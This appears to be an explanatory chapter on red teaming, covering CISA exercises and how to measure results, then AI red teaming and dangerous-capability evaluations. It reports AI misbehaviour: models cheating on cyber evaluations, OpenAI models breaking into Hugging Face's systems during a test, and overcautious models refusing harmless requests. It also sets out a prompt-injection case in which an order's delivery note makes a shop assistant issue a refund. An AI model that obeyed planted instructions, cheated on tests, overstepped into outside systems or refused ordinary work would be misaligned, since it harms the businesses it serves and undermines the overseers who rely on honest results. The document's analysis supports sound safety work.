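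CISA sent the organisation an official warning about the red team's way in, because a real attacker could have used it too. The defenders started searching, declared an incident and spent several weeks cutting off the red team, until it held only four computers. The defenders noticed much less in the Windows network, and they never found the team in an older part of the network that had no security software.

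The red team and its contacts eventually told the defenders to stand down and only watch and report, so that the exercise could continue. The defenders might have taken much longer to notice anything without the warning, and they might have pushed the team out if they hadn't been told to stand down. The exercise therefore doesn't reliably measure either detection or containment.

The team reached a screen used to monitor industrial equipment, but it found no way to reach the equipment itself and had little time left to look. CISA recommended properly separating public servers from the internal network, monitoring both the machines and the traffic between them, and managing all accounts centrally. It also blamed software makers for selling products with unsafe default settings.

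### The same result against two different defences

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two exercises it had run at the same time, one at a government-services organisation and one at a water utility. The red team used comparable methods and gained much the same access at both.

| | Government organisation | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the Windows network | Yes | Yes |
| Access to sensitive business systems and staff email | Yes | Yes |
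| How the team got its lasting foothold | Phishing | The utility gave it a computer after its defenders had stopped the phishing |
| First detection | None until CISA told them | Within minutes |
| Containment | None | Three computers isolated, after 2, 10 and 20 minutes |
| Most urgent repair | Handling of alerts, and authority to act on them | Stored passwords and cloud accounts |

Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that thousands of false alarms hid the real alerts at the government organisation, and some were rated more severe than the real ones. When analysts did examine a real alert, they couldn't work out who owned the server or what it was for, so they marked the alert as a false alarm. The organisation had several security operations centres, which used different software and couldn't see each other's alerts, and the analysts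 had no written procedure for escalating problems. The red team was also reading the analysts' email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

At the water utility, three employees clicked a harmful link, and the defenders isolated all three computers. Staff who knew about the exercise then gave the red team a computer with the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. From there the team found an unencrypted password in a file, took over the Windows network and gained access to every employee's mailbox. The defenders caught the team again at the last machine before the network that controls the water equipment. In the cloud, their alarms went off only after the team was in.

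The utility would probably have stopped this attack on its first day, while the government organisation might have had an intruder for years. If a report listed only the objectives reached, the two organisations would look about the same.

It is harder to say why the utility did better. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary from the water industry's security information service, credits defenders who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly, rather than a bigger budget. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig went further in IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*, saying that the gap "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". Both explanations fit what CISA saw, but two organisations are too few to separate the causes. The attacks also differed, because at the government organisation the team had found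 a web application that still used its factory password, and the team could send its phishing emails from a trusted internal address. One utility's success also doesn't support a headline's claim that the "water sector passes".

### How to measure a result

Tarn Payments can describe its own exercise with five measures, each of which is easy to misread.

The simplest measure is the number of objectives reached. Tarn's red team reached two out of three, but only after the control team had given it a laptop. A board told only "two out of three" will think the outer defences failed, when they held for almost four weeks.

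Time to detection is the time between the intruder's first access and a defender recognising that something is wrong. At Tarn it was 18 days from the day the team received the laptop, or 43 days from the start of active testing. Either figure is reasonable as long as the report gives the starting point. When nobody detects the attack, as at the federal agency, testers can report only a minimum, which depends on how long they stayed.

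Time to containment runs until the intruder can no longer do harm. Organisations often record containment too early, when they isolate the first computer. After several weeks, the infrastructure organisation had removed most of the red team's access, but the team could continue from the four computers it still held.

Calculating the share of red-team actions that raised an alert requires a list of the actions and a rule for what counts as a reaction. After the covert part of the infrastructure exercise, the red team carried out deliberately noticeable actions to see who would respond. CISA gives the total as 13 but describes only 12. People or software reacted to eight of the 12, but four of those reactions were automatic, such as deleting a harmful file, and nobody seems to have followed them up. The share is therefore two thirds if automatic reactions count and one third if they don't.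 Both figures rely on the organisation's own reports, because the exercise had no neutral referee.

One of the 12 actions was a fake ransomware attack, in which a program pretended to lock employees' files. Of the nine employees who saw it, two told the security staff, five probably restarted their computers, and one kept closing the program and carried on working.

Of the five metrics, only the share of findings fixed at retest measures improvement. Tarn had three main findings. Two were fully fixed by September 2028, and the fix for the third was in place only six days a week. A retest can be very small. When the red team at the infrastructure organisation created a powerful new account, nobody noticed, because someone had switched off the alert for it. The organisation switched the alert back on, the team repeated the action, and the alert appeared.

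### What an exercise leaves open

An exercise shows that a route exists but gives little indication of how many others there are. At the federal agency, the team got into the Windows network by phishing. CISA thought an attacker could probably also have got there from the web server by guessing weak passwords for long enough. If the agency had only trained its employees to recognise phishing, it would have left that second route open.

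A failed attack is even harder to interpret. CISA (2023) described an exercise at an organisation with mature security, where the defenders noticed nothing even when the team tried to provoke a response. The team still missed two of its targets. It couldn't get into one because the login required a second proof of identity, which is evidence that the defence worked. It had a workable plan for the other but ran out of time, so that failure doesn't show the target was secure. A summary that listed both as "not compromised" would mislead the board about the second.

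The testers' skill and preparation matter in the same way. The phishing at the infrastructure organisation failed because the team hadn't tested its files against a security product it didn't know was there. An attacker who knew about the product might have got through. The team also tried to crack the passwords of 115 service accounts and failed every time, which is better evidence that the organisation's security was strong.

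Results also go out of date. Cyrille Badeau of the security company Securonix told IT Pro that organisations add applications and employees change jobs, while service accounts stay in place for years. The federal agency's web server became easier to attack within about two weeks, without any change to the server, because somebody published the attack code. Tarn will be a rather different company by its next full exercise than it was at the time of its December 2027 result.

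### Why the weaknesses remain

In its 2003 report *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined why red teams fail. It counted teams that only argue against a plan as red teams. A team may not take its job seriously, or it may lose its independence. It may work too far from decision-makers, have too little contact with the people it is testing, or leak its findings and lose everyone's trust. Most of these problems concern the team's place in the organisation, and CISA's advisories show that this matters just as much when the team breaks into computers.

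Organisations often set the scope of an exercise too narrowly to find the serious problems. Sometimes a manager is protecting a favourite system, but sometimes the organisation simply lacks permission to test more. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely test the connections between organisations, because somebody else owns the other network and the contracts may not allow it. The red team used one of these connections to get from the federal agency to its partner. An organisation can address this by getting the partner's consent before the exercise. Without consent, it can record the connection as untested so that nobody assumes it is safe.

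Warning the defenders can spoil the result, but the red team sometimes has to do it. CISA, for example, could not reasonably have left a critical-infrastructure organisation's public server open to intruders for three months just to avoid affecting its results. In such a case, the testers should report what the defenders noticed before the warning separately from what they noticed afterwards. An organisation that warns its analysts to make them look good has no such justification, and it learns little about how well they detect attacks.

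A report can also reach people who have no power to act on it. At the federal agency, several groups shared responsibility for a single monitoring tool, and the analysts who watched for attacks couldn't quickly change its rules. They also left one kind of network traffic unmonitored because they believed their parent organisation was monitoring it. Paganini quotes CISA's advice that analysts should have "clear authority unhindered by bureaucracy" to contain an attack. Repairs require similar authority, so each finding needs one named owner who controls the budget and staff to fix it. If that person decides to accept the risk instead, the board should know.

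At the infrastructure organisation, the security team had warned management about the outdated software on the web server, and management accepted the risk. An outsider taking part in the programme for reporting flaws then exploited the software. This persuaded management to pay for a protective filter, but the staff set it to monitor attacks without blocking them, and apparently nobody checked that it worked. At least two others had found the problem before CISA's red team did. A technician could check for it in an afternoon by repeating the original attack, which would cost less than another red-team exercise.

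Some findings recur across organisations. The red team found readable passwords at the federal agency, the infrastructure organisation and the water utility. It found unread or misjudged alerts at the federal agency, the infrastructure organisation and the government organisation. The usual advice on alerts is to filter out routine activity until the analysts can read what remains. Chris Oakley of the assurance company LRQA told IT Pro that this is "not glamorous work" and never ends. CISA recommends a similar routine for testing, in which an organisation chooses one attack technique, tries it against its security tools, adjusts them and repeats. Some people who give such advice also sell the products or services it calls for, but these habits depend more on staff time than on software.

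### How good is the evidence that exercises help?

There is little controlled evidence that red teaming makes organisations safer. A convincing study would randomly assign half of a large group of similar organisations to receive red-team exercises, then count the successful attacks on both halves over several years. Serious attacks are rare and organisations often hide them, so the study would have to be very large. Comparing firms that buy exercises with firms that don't would be cheaper but misleading, because the buyers probably already care more about security.

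CISA's advisories are case reports. Most of the organisations volunteered, and CISA chose which results to publish. The 2026 pair comes closest to an experiment, since the same red team attacked two organisations at the same time. But both organisations had the exercise, so the pair compares their defences and can't show whether the exercise improved security. The federal agency improved after its exercise, but it had also just spent three months with CISA's specialists, who might have achieved much of the same improvement without five months of secret attack. The Defense Science Board's conclusions are expert judgement.

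A large company could run a more modest experiment on itself by randomly choosing half of its offices to get a purple-team exercise this year and leaving the rest until next year. It could then carry out the same dozen noticeable actions in every office and count how many of them someone reports.

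## What changes when the thing tested is an AI model?

A red team that tests an AI model still thinks like an attacker, works with permission, reports what it finds and should repeat its attacks after the fixes. Much else changes, including what people mean by "red teaming". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition from the US presidential order on AI in force at the time: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order counted harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and possible misuse among the flaws. This definition is broad enough to cover at least three activities with different goals.

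### Three activities with one name

Marlow Parts, the bicycle-parts company, has added an assistant to its ordering website. The assistant runs on a language model that Marlow rents from a large AI developer. It answers shops' questions about parts, looks up their orders and can refund up to €50 without human approval.

| Activity | What the testers try to do | What counts as a finding | Usual response |
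|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a system that contains AI | Reach data or functions that should be closed to them | They reach them | Change the software and permissions around the model |
| Seeking harmful outputs | Get a harmful answer, by trickery or by ordinary use | The model gives one | Train the model further or add a filter |
| Measuring dangerous capability | Help the model perform a dangerous task as well as it can | The model succeeds | Strengthen safeguards, restrict access or delay release |

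A tester who attacks Marlow's assistant as a system might place an order and write an instruction to the assistant in the delivery note. If the assistant obeys the note and refunds €50 to a stranger, Marlow has a security problem much like the one at its help desk, which resets passwords for plausible callers. Sometimes the flaw has little to do with the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI video-processing service that relied on an outdated component. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video and perhaps reached internal systems. An ordinary penetration tester would have looked for the same flaw.

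An AI model can produce harmful output without an attacker's involvement. For example, a bike shop owner might ask an AI assistant whether a customer can ride for a few more weeks on a fork with a hairline crack. If the assistant says yes, the customer could be seriously injured, even though nobody has stolen anything or bypassed a safeguard.

The developer should test whether the model can break into a power company's network, though Marlow never would, because a user with a jailbreak might one day ask the model to do it. For this test, the developer switches off the safeguards and gives the model good tools, clear instructions, a generous budget and repeated attempts, which testers call elicitation. A model that fails may lack the capability, or the elicitation may have been poor. If the model succeeds, the developer may not want to remove the skill, because defenders can use it to find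 flaws in their own networks.

A company that says it has "red-teamed" its model may have done only one of these things. A model that has never insulted a customer could still be able to break into computer systems.

### What carries over and what doesn't

Permission matters as much as it did in Iowa, and it can be harder to get. Marlow can authorise an attack on its own website, but the model runs on the developer's computers, so Marlow needs the developer's consent too. Independent researchers often have no contract. Feffer and colleagues describe a group that got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data and reported this to its maker, OpenAI. The group published its paper 90 days later, and OpenAI made the attack less likely to work only after that. OpenAI also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) calls for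 legal protection for people who test in good faith. It also proposes a central service that passes each report to every organisation it concerns, since different models can share a flaw.

Randomness in a model's answers makes both the test and the retest harder. Suppose Marlow's assistant approves the cracked fork in 1% of attempts. A tester who asks ten times has a 90% chance of never seeing the bad answer, because 0.99^10 is about 0.90. The chance of missing it is still 37% after 100 attempts, and falls to 5% only after about 300. If a thousand shops ask about cracked forks in a year, about ten will get the dangerous answer. If a tester asks twenty times after a repair, a model that the repair hadn't changed would still give twenty good answers 82% of the time.

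Someone also has to judge whether content is harmful. Sensible people can disagree about whether an answer is hateful, whereas it was clear whether the red team at Tarn Payments had prepared the one-cent payment. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and related attacks. They found that 69 dealt only with "dissentive" risks, whose definition and seriousness people dispute. Only 19 dealt solely with "consentive" risks, which the researchers regard as unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information. Another 14 covered both kinds and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues think the field has spent too much effort on disputed harms. The line they draw between the two kinds is not entirely firm, however, because they count writing phishing material as unacceptable in any context, yet Tarn's red team needed such material for its false invoices.

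Most tests of a model have no blue team. When the assistant approves the cracked fork, no analyst is watching, so testers can't measure the time to detection or containment. Large developers do monitor accounts for misuse, and an exercise could include the people who read the resulting alerts, but sending requests to a model and scoring its answers doesn't test how those people respond.

Finally, a programmer can usually correct a flaw in an ordinary program at a specific place in the code, but the assistant's tendency to approve cracked forks lies somewhere in billions of numbers. The developer can train the model on better answers, but training can change more than the developer intended. Feffer and colleagues cite research on models that had become so cautious that they refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. So after retraining, testers need to repeat their old attacks and also try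 some harmless requests.

Marlow can't retrain a rented model, but it can add a filter that sends every question about cracks to a mechanic, and it can remove the assistant's ability to issue refunds. The filter may miss an oddly worded question. Removing the ability to issue refunds prevents the assistant from issuing them however badly the model behaves.

### Who does the testing

Large developers have their own red teams. Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 and describes it as one of the first in the industry to cover both security and harmful outputs. Between 2021 and the time Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote about their work there, the team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Of these products, 45% were applications and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants), according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares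 insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*.

Microsoft's team plans an operation by describing the system, the person who might cause harm, that person's methods, the weakness and the impact. The person doesn't have to be malicious. At Marlow, it could be a shop owner in a hurry, the weakness could be the model's tendency to agree with customers, and the impact would be a broken fork. Planning this way keeps the testers from collecting strange answers that would never hurt anyone.

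The red team finds problems, the product teams fix them, and the red team attacks again. They repeat this "break-fix" cycle until attacks are difficult enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect the work ever to be complete. Their paper is a good source on how a big company organises testing, but it consists of lessons and selected cases from their own work and doesn't show how much safer the products became.

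Developers also bring in outsiders. Feffer and colleagues studied six public exercises, which tested models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some exercises used hand-picked experts in fields such as law, medicine and national security. Others used crowds of paid online workers or visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference. In some, another language model wrote the attacks.

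The choice of testers affected what they found. Crowd members typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to return to subjects where harmful answers came easily. Experts had more time and sometimes got a model without its safeguards. Two of the six exercises lasted six or seven months before release. A developer testing for attacks on power networks should not rely on conference attendees, though a crowd may notice insults that a small group of security experts would overlook.

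Specialist firms sell red teaming to developers that lack a team or want an outside opinion. Governments have also founded institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, that concentrate on serious dangers. An institute may know more than a company about how hostile states attack networks, and it has no product to sell, but it usually depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model.

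### What red teamers say about their work

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The researchers recruited the first participants through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest others. They revised their questions after two interviews, and the remaining 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. They labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

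Testing often came too late to change much. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described red teaming that began just before public release. A finding at that stage can lead to expensive rework and a missed launch, so managers have a reason to dislike it. One participant said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the blue team win. Another participant's team, working on a weather-forecasting system, fabricated reports of disasters. The managers first thought the reports might do well as social-media promotion, then became furious and ordered the team to stop.

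Both men worked for outside red-teaming firms. Hiring outsiders didn't protect the tests from the client's interests, presumably because the client was paying.

Some organisations had reduced red teaming to a checklist. A participant who tested a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the model reproduce them. Testing from such a list can't reveal harms its compilers didn't think of. An engineer at an e-commerce company said regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so on safety it would "aim to be the second least" compliant.

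Red and blue roles also overlapped. In these companies the "blue team" usually meant the engineers who built the model's defences, and some participants both attacked the system and proposed the repairs. A university researcher thought that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model become less creative, because they look where the training suggests there will be flaws.

The red teams were often small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team had only four part-time interns. Participants who labelled violent or pornographic material found it exhausting, and most of their employers offered no formal psychological support. Eleven participants had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they considered inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

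Seventeen interviews can show how red teaming goes wrong but not how often. Participants recruited one another, five were university researchers, and most of the work concerned harmful content rather than cyberattacks. The long lists of forbidden terms may also be less common outside China. But pressure from managers also occurs elsewhere. In 2003, the Defense Science Board described red teams at the Pentagon that had lost their independence.

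### Is it security theatre?

Security theatre is protection that reassures people without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues argue that AI red teaming comes close to this when companies or governments present it as an answer to every risk. All six exercises they studied found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half published examples of what the testers had found, and none gave the full cost. It was often impossible to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Under these conditions, a company can cite red teaming as evidence that its model is safe, and nobody outside the company can check.

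The researchers also warn that an internal team is unlikely to recommend stopping its employer's product, while an external team may recommend it but cannot enforce it. They propose a list of questions for every exercise, including which version the testers attacked, how much risk is acceptable, who will see the report and who must make the repairs. Tarn had to answer most of these questions in writing before its red team sent the first false invoice.

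Six exercises are a small sample, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more in private. The developers released every model, which could mean that the tests were for show or that the developers fixed enough problems to make release reasonable. An outsider could tell which more easily if the developer had written down beforehand what result would stop or delay the release.

Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red teaming as too narrow. Red teams originally challenged the assumptions behind a plan, but AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming at seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At Marlow, a red team at the design stage would have asked why an assistant that answers questions about brakes needs to be able to issue refunds. Testers who start after the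 launch can spend weeks on clever delivery notes without asking this.

This criticism only partly applies to Microsoft, because about three quarters of the products its team tested were not bare models. Majumdar and colleagues offer an argument and a plan, but they report no experiment showing that the wider method finds more problems. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems that behave unpredictably. Still, the delivery note is dangerous only because of what Marlow connected to the model, so testing the model alone would miss most of the problem.

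Vagueness does have some advantages. Feffer and colleagues report that in all six of their cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A fixed test contains only the questions that somebody thought to include. Marlow could ask its assistant the same 200 questions about brakes every week and never discover that it obeys instructions written in delivery notes, while a curious tester with a free afternoon might find this out.

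Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which runs the same set of tests on different models to compare their scores. Benchmarking works well after red teaming. Once the tester has discovered the problem, Marlow can write fifty delivery notes, count how many the assistant obeys and repeat the count after each repair. Open-ended testing is therefore worth keeping, but testers should still record where they looked, for how long and what they didn't test.

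### How a test result delayed a model

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework sets levels of dangerous capability and says what the company should do when a model reaches them. For cybersecurity, Critical is the level above High. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

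- it can find previously unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from beginning to end against well-defended targets, when a person gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and said it would test the model with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations. It was sensible to act before being sure, because a model under test may be able to break out of a badly secured computer.

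OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards against malicious users and against harmful actions the model might take without permission. Some of the delay resulted from a cyber test in July, during which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

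The designation was based on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra got a perfect score on one of the automated tests, but OpenAI suspected that the training data might have included the test material, so it built another test from more recent flaws. In the expert assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

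OpenAI's description of Astra matches the first condition, which refers to "many" critical systems. But the examples OpenAI published on 1 September come mainly from browsers and one operating system, so it must have relied on judgement, or on unpublished evidence, to conclude that "many" applied. For a safety decision, reaching that conclusion too early is probably better than reaching it too late.

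The release began on 3 September with selected customers. OpenAI had said that only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions at first. The Critical level thus determined how strong the safeguards had to be, rather than forbidding a release, and OpenAI judged that they were strong enough. The company had written the threshold, interpreted the results and decided when the delay could end, so the conflict of interest that worries Feffer and colleagues remains. But unlike in their six cases, a test result changed the timetable and the terms of access. Outsiders can't tell how much earlier Astra would have come out otherwise.

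### What EU law requires

EU law requires providers to test the most advanced AI models. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2025, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce such risks. They must also protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

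A code of practice from July 2025 explains one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting call it a voluntary tool in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show that it has other adequate means of complying. The European Commission says the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

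ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that need particular attention under the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and the capability for cyberattacks. Companies that sign the code must carry out evaluations for each risk they identify. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies as examples. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

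Weak elicitation would make a dangerous model look safe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code therefore requires testers to use methods that match what likely misusers could do, for example in the tools and computing time they give the model. If criminals would build a scaffold around the model, a company can't test it only through a bare chat window.

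Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The code treats evaluation as part of the model's whole life, so testing continues after release.

These duties are much less specific than those for banks. Article 55 sets no minimum length for adversarial testing and no minimum years of experience for testers, whereas Tarn had to meet rules on both. This gives methods room to improve, as they need to, but also permits the vague exercises that Feffer and colleagues criticise.

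The chapter on safety and security covers model providers, but not the systems that other companies build with their models. The developer of Marlow's model may therefore have to test whether the model can attack a power network, but Article 55 doesn't require Marlow to check how its assistant handles a delivery note.

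## How do testers find out what attacks a model can carry out?

Testers measure a model's offensive capability by giving it an attack to carry out on computers they control. They switch off the safeguards first, because otherwise a model that refuses would score zero, just like a model that lacks the skill.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can turn off the filters of commercial models because the developers trust it as a testing partner. In some tests it has given models internet access, since a human attacker would have it. AISI has also tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model and retrain it until it stops refusing.

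Refusal training changes the model itself, so turning off the filters doesn't remove its effects. Testers therefore need to use a version of the model that rarely refuses, or count refusals separately from failed attempts. The rest of their work is elicitation, where every choice can change the score.

### How the testers' choices change the score

Suppose Marlow Parts rents an AI model, and the developer wants to know whether the model could rob a company like Marlow. The testers build a copy of Marlow's network and tell the model to reach the accounts server.

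A long attack produces far more text than fits in a model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, so the scaffold also has to manage that text. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, AISI added a tool that condensed the earlier history so that the models could keep track of it. Without such a tool, a model might spend its second day at Marlow repeating work it had done on the first.

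Testers also set a budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In the joint study, models failed about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each equal gain took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

Lyptus Research, an AI-safety research firm, measured the effect of the budget using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long each task is estimated to take a human expert. Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety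 researchers find*. Lyptus also found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which makes the gain from the extra tokens equal to about ten months of progress.

The larger budget may not explain the whole increase. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary, describes the larger figure as the result of rerunning the tasks that the model had failed, and some of those tasks may have needed only a second try. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, retrying after each failure raises its success rate to 51%, even with the same budget per attempt. Testers could separate the two effects by giving every task the same number of attempts at both budgets.

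AISI found a similar rise in *More compute, more capability*. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. These horizons are for 80% success, so they aren't directly comparable with Lyptus's. AISI also found that tasks that take a person longer need more tokens, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's. A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI recommends testing at several budgets and reporting the score at each. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

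A small fixed token budget helps with comparisons over time. When AISI compared successive models for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the newest models solved so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon for them. Because of the limit, the published horizons understate what those models can do.

Testers also decide how many attempts to allow and how to count them. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, because the chance of failing all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports both measures for OpenAI's Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Astra had an average success rate of 59% but succeeded at least once on nine scenarios out of ten. The average matters more for an attacker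 who gets a single chance before the defenders react. At Marlow, where nobody reads the alerts, an attacker could keep trying, so the chance of succeeding at least once would matter more.

Human hints change what a test measures. If the testers tell the model that Marlow's login page allows unlimited guesses, they have already found the weakness, and a success shows only that the model can exploit it. Hints can still be useful for diagnosis, because a model that fails alone but succeeds after one sentence of advice was missing very little, and the developer should know that. The test report has to mention the hint, for the same reason that Tarn's report had to mention the borrowed laptop.

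Together, such choices can outweigh the difference between models. Peters (2025) estimated that the best models in June 2025 had a horizon of 6 minutes when given a single attempt. Lyptus extended that study and found a horizon about thirty times longer for models released about eight months later. At the rate of progress Lyptus estimated, horizons would grow less than threefold in eight months. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the tasks, scaffolds and budgets, so horizons from separate studies don't belong on the same trend line.

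Thorough elicitation costs money, mainly because testers repeat each task. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and every run cost less than $60, but a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost $10,000. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small token budgets, where nearly every run fails, and falls as the budget grows. It rises again when failing runs spend their extra tokens on dead ends. A criminal gang would care about the budget where the cost per success is lowest, because that is where an attack is cheapest. A hostile state could afford to spend much more, so a test that stops at that budget may underestimate the model's maximum capability.

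### From exam questions to puzzles

Testers use several kinds of test, and the more realistic ones usually cost more and are harder to score.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Answer questions about attacks | Whether the model can act on its answers |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Exploit a weakness to recover a hidden string | Whether it can link many steps across a network |
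| Exploit-development benchmarks | Turn a software flaw into a working attack | Whether it can reach a target and go on from there |
| Cyber ranges | Attack a simulated network from beginning to end | Real users and, so far, defenders who respond |
| Work on real software | Find and exploit flaws that nobody planted | How it compares with other models, once the makers repair the flaws |

Testers can quickly ask a model hundreds of knowledge questions because a program can mark the answers. OCCULT, a set of tests that the US research organisation MITRE published in 2025, included a multiple-choice exam on attackers' methods. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. However, choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than carrying out an attack. OCCULT also included tests in which models acted as attackers in a simulated network.

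In 2024, the Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark, or 3CB, was already giving models a computer and 15 challenges to carry out on it, instead of questions to answer. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could complete some of the reconnaissance and exploitation tasks, while smaller open models completed far fewer. Both projects are now mainly of historical interest, since the models they tested are several generations old.

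Testers still widely use capture-the-flag tasks. AISI sorts its tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 were at the apprentice level, which requires less than a year of experience. In 2025, they began completing expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

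AISI is running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks in the set it uses for time horizons would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the limit. With so few long tasks, AISI can't tell how much harder tasks would have to be for either model to start failing.

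A puzzle is also easier than a real attack in one respect, because its author has made sure that a solution exists. A real attacker may spend a week on a system that has no usable flaw. Automatic scoring checks only whether the model submitted the right hidden string, so a model that found the string without solving the puzzle still passes. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so somebody has to check how the model got its answer.

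### ExploitBench and memorised answers

An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a software flaw. ExploitBench tests whether a model can develop exploits for flaws that are already public. According to Goryachev, Astra scored 100% on it and the previous OpenAI model scored 78.5%.

Contamination makes such a score hard to interpret. Once a flaw is public, the software's maker publishes a fix, and researchers may post explanations or even a finished exploit. If these texts enter the next model's training data, the model can reproduce a solution it could not have worked out itself. It will then score high on the old flaws, but the developer will learn little about how well it can exploit new ones.

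OpenAI responded by building a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' programs. The flaws had all become public between June and August 2026, so explanations of them had little time to reach Astra's training data. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the recent flaws may also be harder. Testers could check this by running an older model, trained before any of the flaws became public, on both versions. If its score fell just as sharply, the difficulty of the flaws would explain the drop. OpenAI found that Astra gained control of the target program far more often than its predecessor on the new version, using far fewer tokens, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of Astra's improvement.

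Even without contamination, the old score would not show the limit of the model's ability because, as noze points out, a perfect score means the model has exhausted the test. The new version leaves room for later models to score higher, but it will need replacing once its flaws appear in training data.

During the new test, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. A benchmark built from known flaws has no extra points for this, even though finding an unknown flaw is usually the more dangerous skill. The scores come from the version of Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which OpenAI offers for defensive security work. The public version is more restricted.

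### The Last Ones

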